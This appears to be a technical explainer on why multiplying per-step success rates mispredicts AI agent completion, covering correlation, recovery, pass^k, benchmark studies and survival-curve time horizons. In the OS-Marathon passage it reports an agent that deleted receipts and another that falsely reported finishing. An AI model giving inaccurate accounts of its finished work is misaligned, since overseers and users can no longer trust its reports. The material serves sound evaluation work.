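The limits are much less useful for long tasks. If each of twenty steps has a success rate of 0.949, the product is 0.35, but an evaluator who knows only the separate rates can't rule out any success rate from 0 to 0.949 for the whole task.

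### Shared causes

Steps often succeed or fail together because they share a cause, such as a skilled technician, a slow network or an unusually easy case. This usually makes the true success rate higher than the product of the steps' success rates. In the extreme case, illustrated by the two-milestone example of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the true rate is *r* and the product is *r*².

A milder one is a mixture of easy and hard cases. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 at each of twenty steps, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.91. Testing each step on an even mix of cases gives a rate of 0.95 per step, and multiplying these gives 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, for the whole task. But the easy cases finish 82% of the time and the hard ones 15%, so the true average is 0.48. The hard cases tend to fail early, so easy cases make up a growing share of the runs still going,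 and the conditional success rate rises from 0.95 at the first step to nearly 0.98 at the last.

For two steps, one number describes the effect. If ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The copy succeeds at a rate of 0.90 and the step after it at 0.92. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is the product, 0.828. A correlation of 0.3 between them raises that chance to 0.852.

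The correlation can also be negative, which makes the product too high. This happens when conditions that help one step hinder another. For example, a technician who rushes may finish the copy before the connection times out but then make mistakes when reapplying the changes.

With three or more steps, the success rate of each step and the correlations between pairs don't always determine the success rate of the whole task. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Step 1 succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step 2 if the second does, and step 3 if the two coins match. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, and each step succeeds half the time, so the product of the rates is 1/8. But step 3 always succeeds when steps 1 and 2 both do, so the true rate is 1/4. If step 3 instead succeeds when the coins differ, the individual rates and correlations stay the same, but the true rate is zero.

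### Carried-over damage

Unnoticed faults from an earlier step, such as damaged records in the copied database, have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of the copies that seem successful contain damaged records, and reapplying the changes always fails on those copies. The conditional success rate of reapplying the changes in real runs is then 0.95 × 0.92, or 0.874, and the success rate of the whole restoration falls from 0.75 to 0.71.

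That is below the lower limit of 0.72, which was supposed to hold however failures at different steps are related. The limit failed because one of the rates used to calculate it was wrong. Each rate must describe the step as it occurs in real runs, but 0.92 is the rate for a step that always starts from a clean copy. Replacing 0.92 with 0.874 reduces the lower limit to 0.67.

Shared causes and carried-over damage can occur in the same task, and their effects may partly cancel. If a product estimate agrees with a few full runs, that agreement is therefore weak evidence that the steps are independent.

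### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated whole

Some AI agents report how confident they are in each step. These confidences are calibrated if they match the observed success rates, so that 80% of the steps given 80% confidence succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that multiplying calibrated confidences can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds.

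Their counterexample has two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, both confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

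The second half of the example depends on what counts as a successful step. A stricter definition would count step 1 as successful only if the run could still succeed afterwards. Step 1 would then never succeed, because the toss that lets it reach its own goal also makes step 2 fail, and a confidence of 50% would no longer be calibrated. However, nobody can tell during a run whether a step meets this definition. Lin and colleagues point out that judging this is the same problem as predicting whether the run will succeed.

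They also derive how far a step's conditional rate q differs from its overall rate p:

q − p = ρ√(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

R is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ is the correlation between that event and success at the present step. The last factor grows as R falls, so a weak correlation matters more late in a task. For a step with p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the conditional success rate is 0.961 if 80% of runs have succeeded so far and 0.994 if only 20% have. In the second case, the chance of failure is less than 1%, compared with 5% if there were no correlation.

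The formula also implies that when these correlations are positive or zero, the product of the steps' overall rates cannot exceed the true success rate. In one of the researchers' tests on AI agents, the product was too low. If multiplying an agent's stated confidences gives a figure far above its actual success rate, positive dependence alone can't be the reason, and an evaluator should check whether the confidences themselves are too high.

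### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers often draw a system as a **reliability block diagram**, in which components are boxes connected by lines. The system works if a path of working boxes connects the two ends of the diagram. Boxes one after another on a single line are in series, and all of them must work. Boxes on separate branches that split and rejoin are in parallel, and one working branch is enough.

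For independent boxes in parallel, the engineer multiplies the chances of failure instead of the chances of success:

P(at least one of m works) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose the database team copies the backup to two servers at once. The diagram still has five positions in a row, but the third now splits into two branches. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the success rate of the whole restoration rises from 0.75 to 0.82.

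Both copies will fail, however, if the backup file itself is unreadable. The **beta-factor model** allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together. If each fails with probability q, then

P(all m fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^m

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the probability that both copies fail is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 0.026, instead of 0.01. The whole restoration then succeeds 81% of the time. A third server would help little, since the common cause accounts for 0.020 of the 0.026.

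The correction is far larger for components that rarely fail. If ten independent components each fail one time in 100, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the beta-factor model for electronic safety systems. Analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which can distinguish a cause that disables two components from one that disables them all.

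When components can fail from a common cause, a set of backups is less reliable, but a series is more likely to succeed than you would calculate by multiplying its components' success rates. Five independent components in series, each with a 5% chance of failure, all work 77% of the time. If a fifth of each component's failures come from a cause common to all five, they all work about 81% of the time, because more of the failures happen in the same runs.

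### Dependence between human actions

People make linked mistakes as well. Someone who has misread a situation once is likely to misread it again, and a colleague who checks the work may trust it too readily. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear power plants, accounts for this with five levels of dependence. An analyst chooses a level by how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. A formula then calculates the chance of failing the second task after failing the first from *k*, the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent.

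Suppose a technician checks that the team has the right backup and a colleague checks again. Each would miss a wrong backup one time in 100 when working independently, so *k* is 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance of a second failure | With *k* = 0.01 | Both miss it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.010 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.060 | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.151 | 151 |
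| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.505 | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 1,000 |

All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, with *a* equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When *k* is small, the analyst's choice of dependence level affects the result much more than *k* does. Even at low dependence, the chance of a second failure is at least 1 in 20, however careful the colleague is.

These weights have no documented basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the THERP handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The two researchers estimated *a* from the mistakes of student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. If the first of two actions fails in *w* trials and both fail in *m*, then

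*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / (*w*(1 − *k*))

For the eight listed pairs of actions, *a* ranges from 20% to 100%, so no single level would fit them all. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different windows of the control display, as one would expect if operators carry a misreading of one window into their next action in that window.

The estimates are still uncertain because each of the eight is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also could not measure *k* without the influence of earlier actions, so they took a standard value of 0.001 from another method. The students failed the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials, which suggests that 0.001 may be much too low for them. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the second action failed in 20% of the trials where the first had failed. If students fail that second action 20% of the time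 even without the influence of the first, the true dependence is zero.

A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids fixed weights. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next action, for example by leaving less time, and then recalculates the chance that the next action fails. This makes the reason for the dependence explicit, but the analyst still has to notice it. Some analysts also set a minimum for the probability that every human action in a sequence fails, because multiplying many small probabilities can give an implausibly low result.

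### Recovery

So far, any failed step has counted as a failed run. But people and AI agents often notice and fix their mistakes. When they do, the product of first-attempt success rates is the chance of a run with no mistakes, which can be much lower than the chance of finishing the task.

If a step succeeds at first with probability p, and someone catches and repairs a failure with probability r, the step's effective success rate is

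p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.99. The change looks small for one step but is large over twenty:

| Failures repaired | Effective rate per step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

The formula assumes that a repaired step is as good as one that succeeded on the first try. r must also include the chance of noticing the failure. A technician who can repair every fault but notices only half of them has an r of 0.5.

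Retrying a failed step is often a poor repair, because the cause of the first failure may still be present. A second attempt at the copy raises that step's success rate to 0.99 only if it is independent of the first. If half of all copy failures come from an unreadable backup, a second attempt can't repair those. If it has a 90% chance of repairing the rest, r is 0.45 and the step's success rate rises only to 0.945.

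Checking can also do harm. Suppose the person who checks each of the twenty steps also wrongly rejects 2% of correct work, and redoing that work succeeds only 80% of the time. The effective success rate per step then falls from 0.99 to 0.986, and the success rate for all twenty steps falls from 0.82 to 0.76.

Some failures also cannot be repaired. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two steps with the same failure rate can therefore have very different effects on whether the whole task fails, and a single average value of r would hide this difference. To predict completion, an evaluator needs to record what happened after each failure as well as the number of failures.

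### Repeating a task and completing its parts

Evaluators of AI agents also use powers of a success rate to measure consistency. **Pass^k** is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass^k equals p^k, which is also the product estimate for k equally reliable steps. Each attempt in pass^k repeats the same task from the same starting state, so an error in one attempt can't damage the next. The parts of a longer task, however, differ from one another, and each starts from the state the earlier parts left. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.59 on it, but an evaluator can't infer from this how often the agent would complete a project with five such tasks in sequence.

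In the database example, one restoration has a 0.75 chance of succeeding. If restorations are independent, the chance that the next four all succeed is 0.75⁴, or about 0.31. This is pass^4 for the whole task. The four restorations take twenty steps in total, but no restoration depends on the result of another.

An evaluator has to calculate pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, for each task separately and then average the results. Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 50%. One always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, so its average pass^8 is 0.50. The other completes each task half the time, so its average pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power would give 0.004 for both agents, which is wrong for the first.

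The evaluator has to estimate pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 instead gives 0.56. This method gives slightly high estimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

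## Whether step success rates predict what AI agents complete

Testing the product estimate on AI agents requires measuring how often the same agents pass each step separately and how often they complete the whole task made up of those steps. Studies that measured both have found the estimate too low in some cases and too high in others. In one study, agents completed long chains of subtasks far more often than the estimate predicted. In another, agents failed stages of a full run that they had passed when tested separately.

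### Chains of twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on work with application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. The researchers work at Postman, which makes software for API developers. Each task starts with a failed request. In one task, a nightly data transfer stops because an access token has expired. The agent has to find out how to renew the token, fetch the current reading, and report its value and reference number.

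The researchers built 13 simulated environments, which they call worlds. Eleven contain a sequence of 20 subtasks, and the other two have shorter sequences. The researchers built each subtask from the state left by a successful run of the earlier ones. They used it both as a separate test and as the last step of a chain that starts from the untouched world. Every model attempted each of the 241 separate subtasks and 226 chains five times.

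In a study by Wan and colleagues, AI models passed 92.9% of their attempts at separate subtasks. Raising that average to the 20th power predicts a success rate of about 23% for a chain of 20 subtasks. Wan and colleagues instead multiplied the rates for each model in each world and then averaged the products, which avoids the error of averaging over easy and hard cases before multiplying. Their method predicted 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4% of 855 runs. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%.

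These figures cover nine of the eleven worlds that have 20 subtasks. No model completed the full chain in the other two, although a reference solution does. In those two worlds, the grader checks intermediate steps that the chain's instructions don't mention, so the failures may come from incomplete instructions rather than weak models. Leaving these worlds out makes the product look worse as a predictor, because it cannot be too low where the success rate is zero. But even if the product had been 100% in both, the average prediction for all eleven worlds would be only 52%, compared with an observed success rate of 60.9%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the omission.

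### Two explanations for the difference

Wan and colleagues offer selective grading as one explanation. A chain's instructions state a single goal centred on its last subtask. The grader checks only the result of that subtask and any earlier results that later subtasks depend on, so an agent can skip the rest. The median successful run used only 14 tool calls for 20 subtasks.

The product therefore includes more success rates than the task requires. A prediction of 41.4% for 20 subtasks implies a success rate of about 95.7% for each. An agent that had to pass only seven independent subtasks at that rate would succeed 73% of the time, close to the 74.4% the researchers observed. Selective grading could explain the whole difference between the predicted and observed rates, even if the subtasks were independent.

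The researchers' other explanation is correlated competence: a model that handles the early subtasks of a world tends to handle the later ones too. Lasting differences between models or between worlds cannot explain the gap, because the researchers calculated a separate product for each model in each world. The correlation would have to come from differences between runs of the same model in the same world. For example, an agent that happens to read the documentation carefully at the start may do better throughout that run. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from selective grading. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to grade all 20 subtasks in every chain run and compare each conditional success rate with the stand-alone rate.

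Most of the failures were also in two of the nine worlds. Of the 219 failed runs, 169 left the simulated system in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these were in those two worlds, where only 11% of runs succeeded. In the other seven worlds, 92% of the 20-subtask runs succeeded, about the same rate as for a single subtask.

The average of 74.4% therefore describes neither group of worlds. If the subtasks in the two difficult worlds were about as easy as the average, the product was much too high there and much too low in the other seven. Wan and colleagues note that large errors in individual worlds cancelled out even for chains of two subtasks. A prediction based on the product could be badly wrong in either direction for a single workflow, and nine worlds are too few to show which error is more common.

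### Stages that agents fail only in a full run

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a seven-stage analysis of experiments with fruit flies. In these experiments, neuroscientists use light to change the activity of chosen neurons and film how the flies walk. The analysis tracks the flies in the video, locates points on their bodies, identifies when they are walking, and tests whether the light changed how long their feet stayed on the ground. The agents had to write the software for each stage, which takes a specialist several hours to several months.

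Four agents attempted each stage separately, and two of them also attempted the whole analysis. Each agent had three trials per stage and three for the whole analysis if it attempted it. The agents passed several separate stages reliably, but they failed all 12 trials of body tracking, which follows each fly through the video. Neither agent that attempted the whole analysis completed it. Multiplying the success rates of the separate stages also gives zero, because the rate for body tracking is zero. This match does not show how accurate the multiplication would be for a task where agents sometimes pass every stage.

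The study does show that agents can succeed less often at other stages in a full run than when they attempt each stage alone. Horstmann and colleagues graded three of the stages on data that did not depend on the agent's earlier results, so a mistake in body tracking could not lower these grades. The agents still did worse on all three in a full run. One of these stages, keypoint tracking, requires locating 21 points on each fly's body, and the pass mark is 1. The average score fell from 1.38 to 0.70 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from 1.36 to 0.25 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

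The agents put less work into each stage when they had to do all seven. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for less time, and Codex left out a training technique it had used in every separate trial. Nearly half of the model files the agents submitted for keypoint tracking and walking detection broke the required format and could not run, although the instructions gave the same format in both settings. Testing a stage separately misses this effect because the agent has nothing else to do.

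### Inserting correct intermediate results

Horstmann and colleagues then took the programs that the agents had written during the full runs and supplied them with correct intermediate results. The programs stayed the same, so any change in the final result came from their inputs. These are the average scores on the last stage, the statistical comparison, with the number of trials that passed:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
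|---|---|---|
| Stage attempted separately | 1.00 (3 of 3) | 0.73 (1 of 3) |
| Full run | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.30 (0 of 3) |
| Full run with correct body tracking | 0.53 (0 of 3) | 0.33 (0 of 3) |
| Full run with all earlier results correct | 0.93 (2 of 3) | 0.83 (1 of 3) |

Correcting the body tracking made little difference to the final stage, even though no agent could do body tracking, because the final stage also used faulty results from other stages. Correcting all the earlier results removed most of the loss, so most of the failure at the final stage came from bad inputs rather than from the programs written for that stage.

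For Claude Code, a small difference remains between 0.93 and 1.00. Horstmann and colleagues attribute it to a weaker program for the last stage, but only one trial failed, which could be chance. Codex scored slightly higher with correct inputs than when it attempted the stage separately, but the difference was well within the variation between trials. Three trials can indicate roughly where the failures arose, but they are too few to give a reliable conditional success rate for any stage. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.4, and Wan and colleagues' panel already includes newer versions of both models.

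### Earlier mistakes in the agent's context

A model's mistakes can also make it worse at later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their context, the text they were working from, contained their own earlier mistakes. The researchers call this effect **self-conditioning**. Context length did not fully explain it, and it also occurred in larger models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were less affected.

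Self-conditioning can lower the completion rate of tasks in which an agent can make a mistake, repair it and continue, because the record of the mistake stays in the context after the repair. The earlier recovery formula leaves out this effect. The effect does not arise in a task that fails at the first mistake, because every run still in progress has a context without mistakes.

In the earlier example, an agent makes mistakes on 5% of the steps in a 20-step task, repairs 80% of them, and completes the task 82% of the time. If its mistake rate rises to 10% for the rest of the run after the first mistake, the completion rate falls to 77%. Testing single steps in a context without earlier mistakes would not show this drop.

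An evaluator can also underestimate how often an agent completes a task that requires every step to be right the first time. This happens when the step success rates come from full runs that continue after a mistake. Later steps in those runs look harder than they are for an agent that has made no mistakes, so multiplying the rates makes the estimate too low.

### A million steps without an error

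In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) successfully used tests of single steps to plan a very long run. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

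The researchers called an AI model separately for each move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current disk positions and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which became the input for the next call. To estimate the error rate, the researchers tested several models on randomly chosen steps and gave them the correct positions each time.

They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small OpenAI model, which made an error on the order of once in 1,000 steps when its answers were short. At that rate, the product estimate for the whole puzzle is effectively zero. The researchers therefore added voting. For each step, the system collects answers until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

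1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | About 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The researchers calculated that they needed a lead of three for at least a 95% chance of success. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system then solved the whole puzzle without an error.

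One successful run is weak evidence that the true success rate is 95%, since a system that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of producing one. The voting provides better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the calculation predicted.

The extrapolation worked because of two features of the Towers of Hanoi. First, a program can calculate the correct answer to every step in advance, so the researchers could test any step without playing through the earlier ones. Second, the model needs to know only the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. If every earlier move was correct, a step in the full run therefore receives the same input as in the test, so its stand-alone success rate equals its conditional success rate.

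The steps are also very similar, and the measured error rates hardly changed as the researchers added disks. Each call starts with a new context, so earlier mistakes can't cause self-conditioning. The list of steps is complete, with no unlisted waiting, planning or final delivery. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and acknowledge that finding one is a different and more open-ended problem.

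Even here, the average error rate did not guarantee success. If the model gets one step wrong 60% of the time, that step barely changes the average, and a sample of 10,000 steps would miss it 99% of the time. But voting that requires a lead of three votes would choose the wrong answer at that step 77% of the time, causing the whole run to fail. Requiring a larger lead would make failure even more likely.

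Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of such difficult steps. When they accepted long answers and corrected badly formatted ones, the first two answers were both wrong at many more steps than expected if errors were independent. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers reduced the problem, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. Averages from sampled steps are therefore safe to rely on only if no step is much harder than the rest, or if the system can detect the difficult ones.

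Dividing a task between separate calls does not help if damage can pass from one call to the next. When *OS-Marathon* added a coordinating agent that divided each long computer task and gave every subtask to a new agent, the share of subtasks completed fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one expense report, the agent on the fifth subtask removed receipts it wrongly thought were incorrect and failed to upload them again. The next agent, unaware of the mistake, uploaded only its own receipt and reported that it had finished. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, voting could correct a wrong move before the next call received it.

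### Success on longer tasks

People sometimes take an agent's success rate on short tasks as a step success rate and multiply it to predict success on longer ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, provide data on this calculation, although their long tasks are not chains of their short ones. They tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks, making three attempts at each with the standard agent setup. The averages were:

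| Estimated human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than multiplying short-task success rates predicts. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as equivalent to four short ones, so a model that passes a share *p* of short tasks should pass *p*⁴ of the longer ones. Qwen3 30B, for example, passed 22.2% of the longer tasks, but this calculation predicts 33.0%.

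Their full results do not support such a general conclusion. On tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, eight of the ten models did better than the predicted *p*⁴. Mistral 24B, for example, passed 62.6% against a prediction of 29.5%. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which the researchers treat as equivalent to two short tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The exponent of four is also questionable, because a task of 30 to 120 minutes takes at least six times as long as one of up to five minutes. A larger exponent would lower the predictions, so the eight models would exceed them by more.

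The researchers attribute the fast decline to positively correlated errors, but if each step's success rate is held fixed, positive correlation makes completing the whole task more likely. Their other evidence suggests that the longer tasks contain harder steps. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. Mistakes in earlier subtasks cannot have caused those failures.

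The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An estimate that multiplies short-task success rates together in proportion to human time would miss this difference.

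### Average progress and completion

The best agent in *OS-Marathon*, GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use, filled in 68.3% of individual fields correctly. It completed 51.4% of subtasks, such as entering one receipt in full, but only 11.5% of whole tasks.

Agents that complete about 50% of subtasks on average can have very different task completion rates. An agent that completes every subtask in half of its runs and none in the other half finishes half of its tasks, while one that completes exactly half of the subtasks in every run finishes none. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five supporting files, then wrote the email for the claim but attached nothing and did not send it. The subtasks it completed still count toward the average, even though the insurer received nothing.

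These results do not test the product estimate, because the subtask figures come from full runs rather than separate trials. The subtask and whole-task scores are also not exactly comparable. Human testers completed 82.6% of whole tasks but only 80.5% of subtasks, which would be impossible if every task required all its subtasks and both averages weighted each task equally. The difference between 51.4% and 11.5% is therefore approximate, but it is far too large for subtask progress to serve as a completion rate.

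### When the product is too low or too high

An evaluator who has only stand-alone success rates can often judge the likely direction of the error by checking how the full task differs from the separate tests:

| Condition in the full task | Product estimate | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader does not require every step | Too low | List the steps that a successful run needs |
| Agents repair mistakes that count as failures in the separate tests | Too low | Record the result after each repair |
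| A run that starts well tends to continue well | Too low | Compare conditional and stand-alone rates |
| Undetected errors damage later inputs | Too high | Insert correct intermediate results |
| Agents do less careful work when they have more to do | Too high | Grade stages of full runs on independent data |
| The separate tests omit a step, such as delivering the answer | Too high | Compare the final state with what the user receives |

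Several of these conditions can occur together. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps when it does them separately, so the product of its success rates over 20 steps is 0.36. In a full run, the heavier workload doubles its mistake rate to 10%, but it repairs half of its mistakes. Its effective success rate per step is still 0.95, and it completes 36% of full runs. The product is right only because the repairs offset the extra mistakes. If a new version repairs 80% of its mistakes and is otherwise unchanged, it will complete 67% of full runs, while the product will still be 0.36.

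## How success falls as tasks get longer

An evaluator who has not tested the steps of a task may still know how long the task takes a person. If an agent's success rate falls in a regular way as tasks get longer, a curve fitted to its results on tasks of known length gives an estimate of its success rate on an untested task. Several curves fit the data on AI agents about equally well, but their estimates differ widely for tasks much longer or much shorter than the agent's 50% time horizon.

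### Survival curves and hazard rates

A **survival curve** shows the chance S(t) that something, such as a machine, has not failed by time t. For an AI agent, t is how long a task takes a human, and S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length.

The **hazard rate** is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose it is constant at *h* per minute, and divide a task of t minutes into n equal stretches. The agent fails in each stretch with a probability of about *h*t/n, so it gets through all of them with a probability of (1 − *h*t/n)^n. As the stretches become shorter, this approaches

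S(t) = e^(−*h*t)

This exponential curve is the product estimate for a task made of very many small, equally reliable steps. The success rate halves every ln 2 / *h* minutes. This is the **half-life**, T, so S(t) = 0.5^(t/T). With a hazard rate of 1% per minute, T is 69 minutes, so the agent completes half of all 69-minute tasks and a quarter of tasks twice as long. After an hour without a failure, it still has a 50% chance of getting through the next 69 minutes.

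### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Ord used data from Kwa and colleagues and compared exponential curves with the logistic curves they had fitted. He judged that the exponential curves fitted some models better and others worse, and did about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential curves because they have one adjustable number instead of two.

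Ord also suggested that success falls with task length because longer tasks contain more steps and failing any one of them ends the attempt. If the hazard is constant, the way a task is divided doesn't change its overall success rate, so an hour's work has the same rate whether the evaluator treats it as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

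Under this proposal, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* is T × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700 (Ord's list misprints this last figure as 1/70). If time horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

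Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, and the measured one was 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

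The proposed mechanism has weaker support than the curve. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, so failing one step usually doesn't end the attempt. They also read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were better at trying something else after an action failed. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failed runs, but o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it.

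### The log-logistic and Weibull curves

METR's curve comes from the theory of testing people. In **item response theory**, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ T − log₂ t)))

Here T is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure, the ratio of failures to successes, by e^*b*. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the slope averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.82. Written in ordinary time, the same curve is

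S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β), with β = *b* / ln 2

Statisticians call it a **log-logistic** curve. A slope of 0.6 per doubling gives a β of 0.87. If the curve is treated as the survival curve of a single task, its hazard rate falls throughout the task whenever β is 1 or less.

The **Weibull curve** is a more direct extension of Ord's proposal:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^*k*)

The hazard rate stays constant if the shape parameter *k* is 1, which gives the exponential curve again. As the task goes on, the rate falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With a *k* of 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the elapsed length doubles.

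In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and his results changed Ord's mind. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The value changed little as models improved, but newer models had a lower hazard rate at every length. For the human baseliners, *k* was about 0.37.

A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, because it includes the exponential curve as a special case. Ord therefore gave more weight to *k* being significantly below 1 for every model. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that this overlap makes errors in different models' horizons highly correlated. If the collection happened to include some unusually hard short tasks, they would lower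 *k* for every model.

A low *k* is an advantage only on long tasks. Suppose a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon T, with a *k* of 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. The person completes 31% of tasks of length 4T and the agent 20%, but on tasks of length 0.1T the person completes 74% and the agent 84%. The human *k* is uncertain because it combines people of different ability, some of whom gave up because of the payment scheme.

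The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit almost equally well, though Ord reports a slight advantage for the log-logistic. METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, while the Weibull curve and METR's usual curve did about as well as each other. Letting each model have its own slope made predictions slightly worse, so the data are probably too noisy to show how the curve's shape differs between models.

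### The same 50% horizon with different curves

These are the predictions of the three curves when they all have the same 50% horizon, T:

| | Exponential | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at length T/4 | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Success at length T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at length 2T | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success at length 4T | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Success at length 16T | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |
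| 80% horizon | T/3.1 | T/6.6 | T/5.0 |
| 99% horizon | T/69 | T/1,160 | T/200 |

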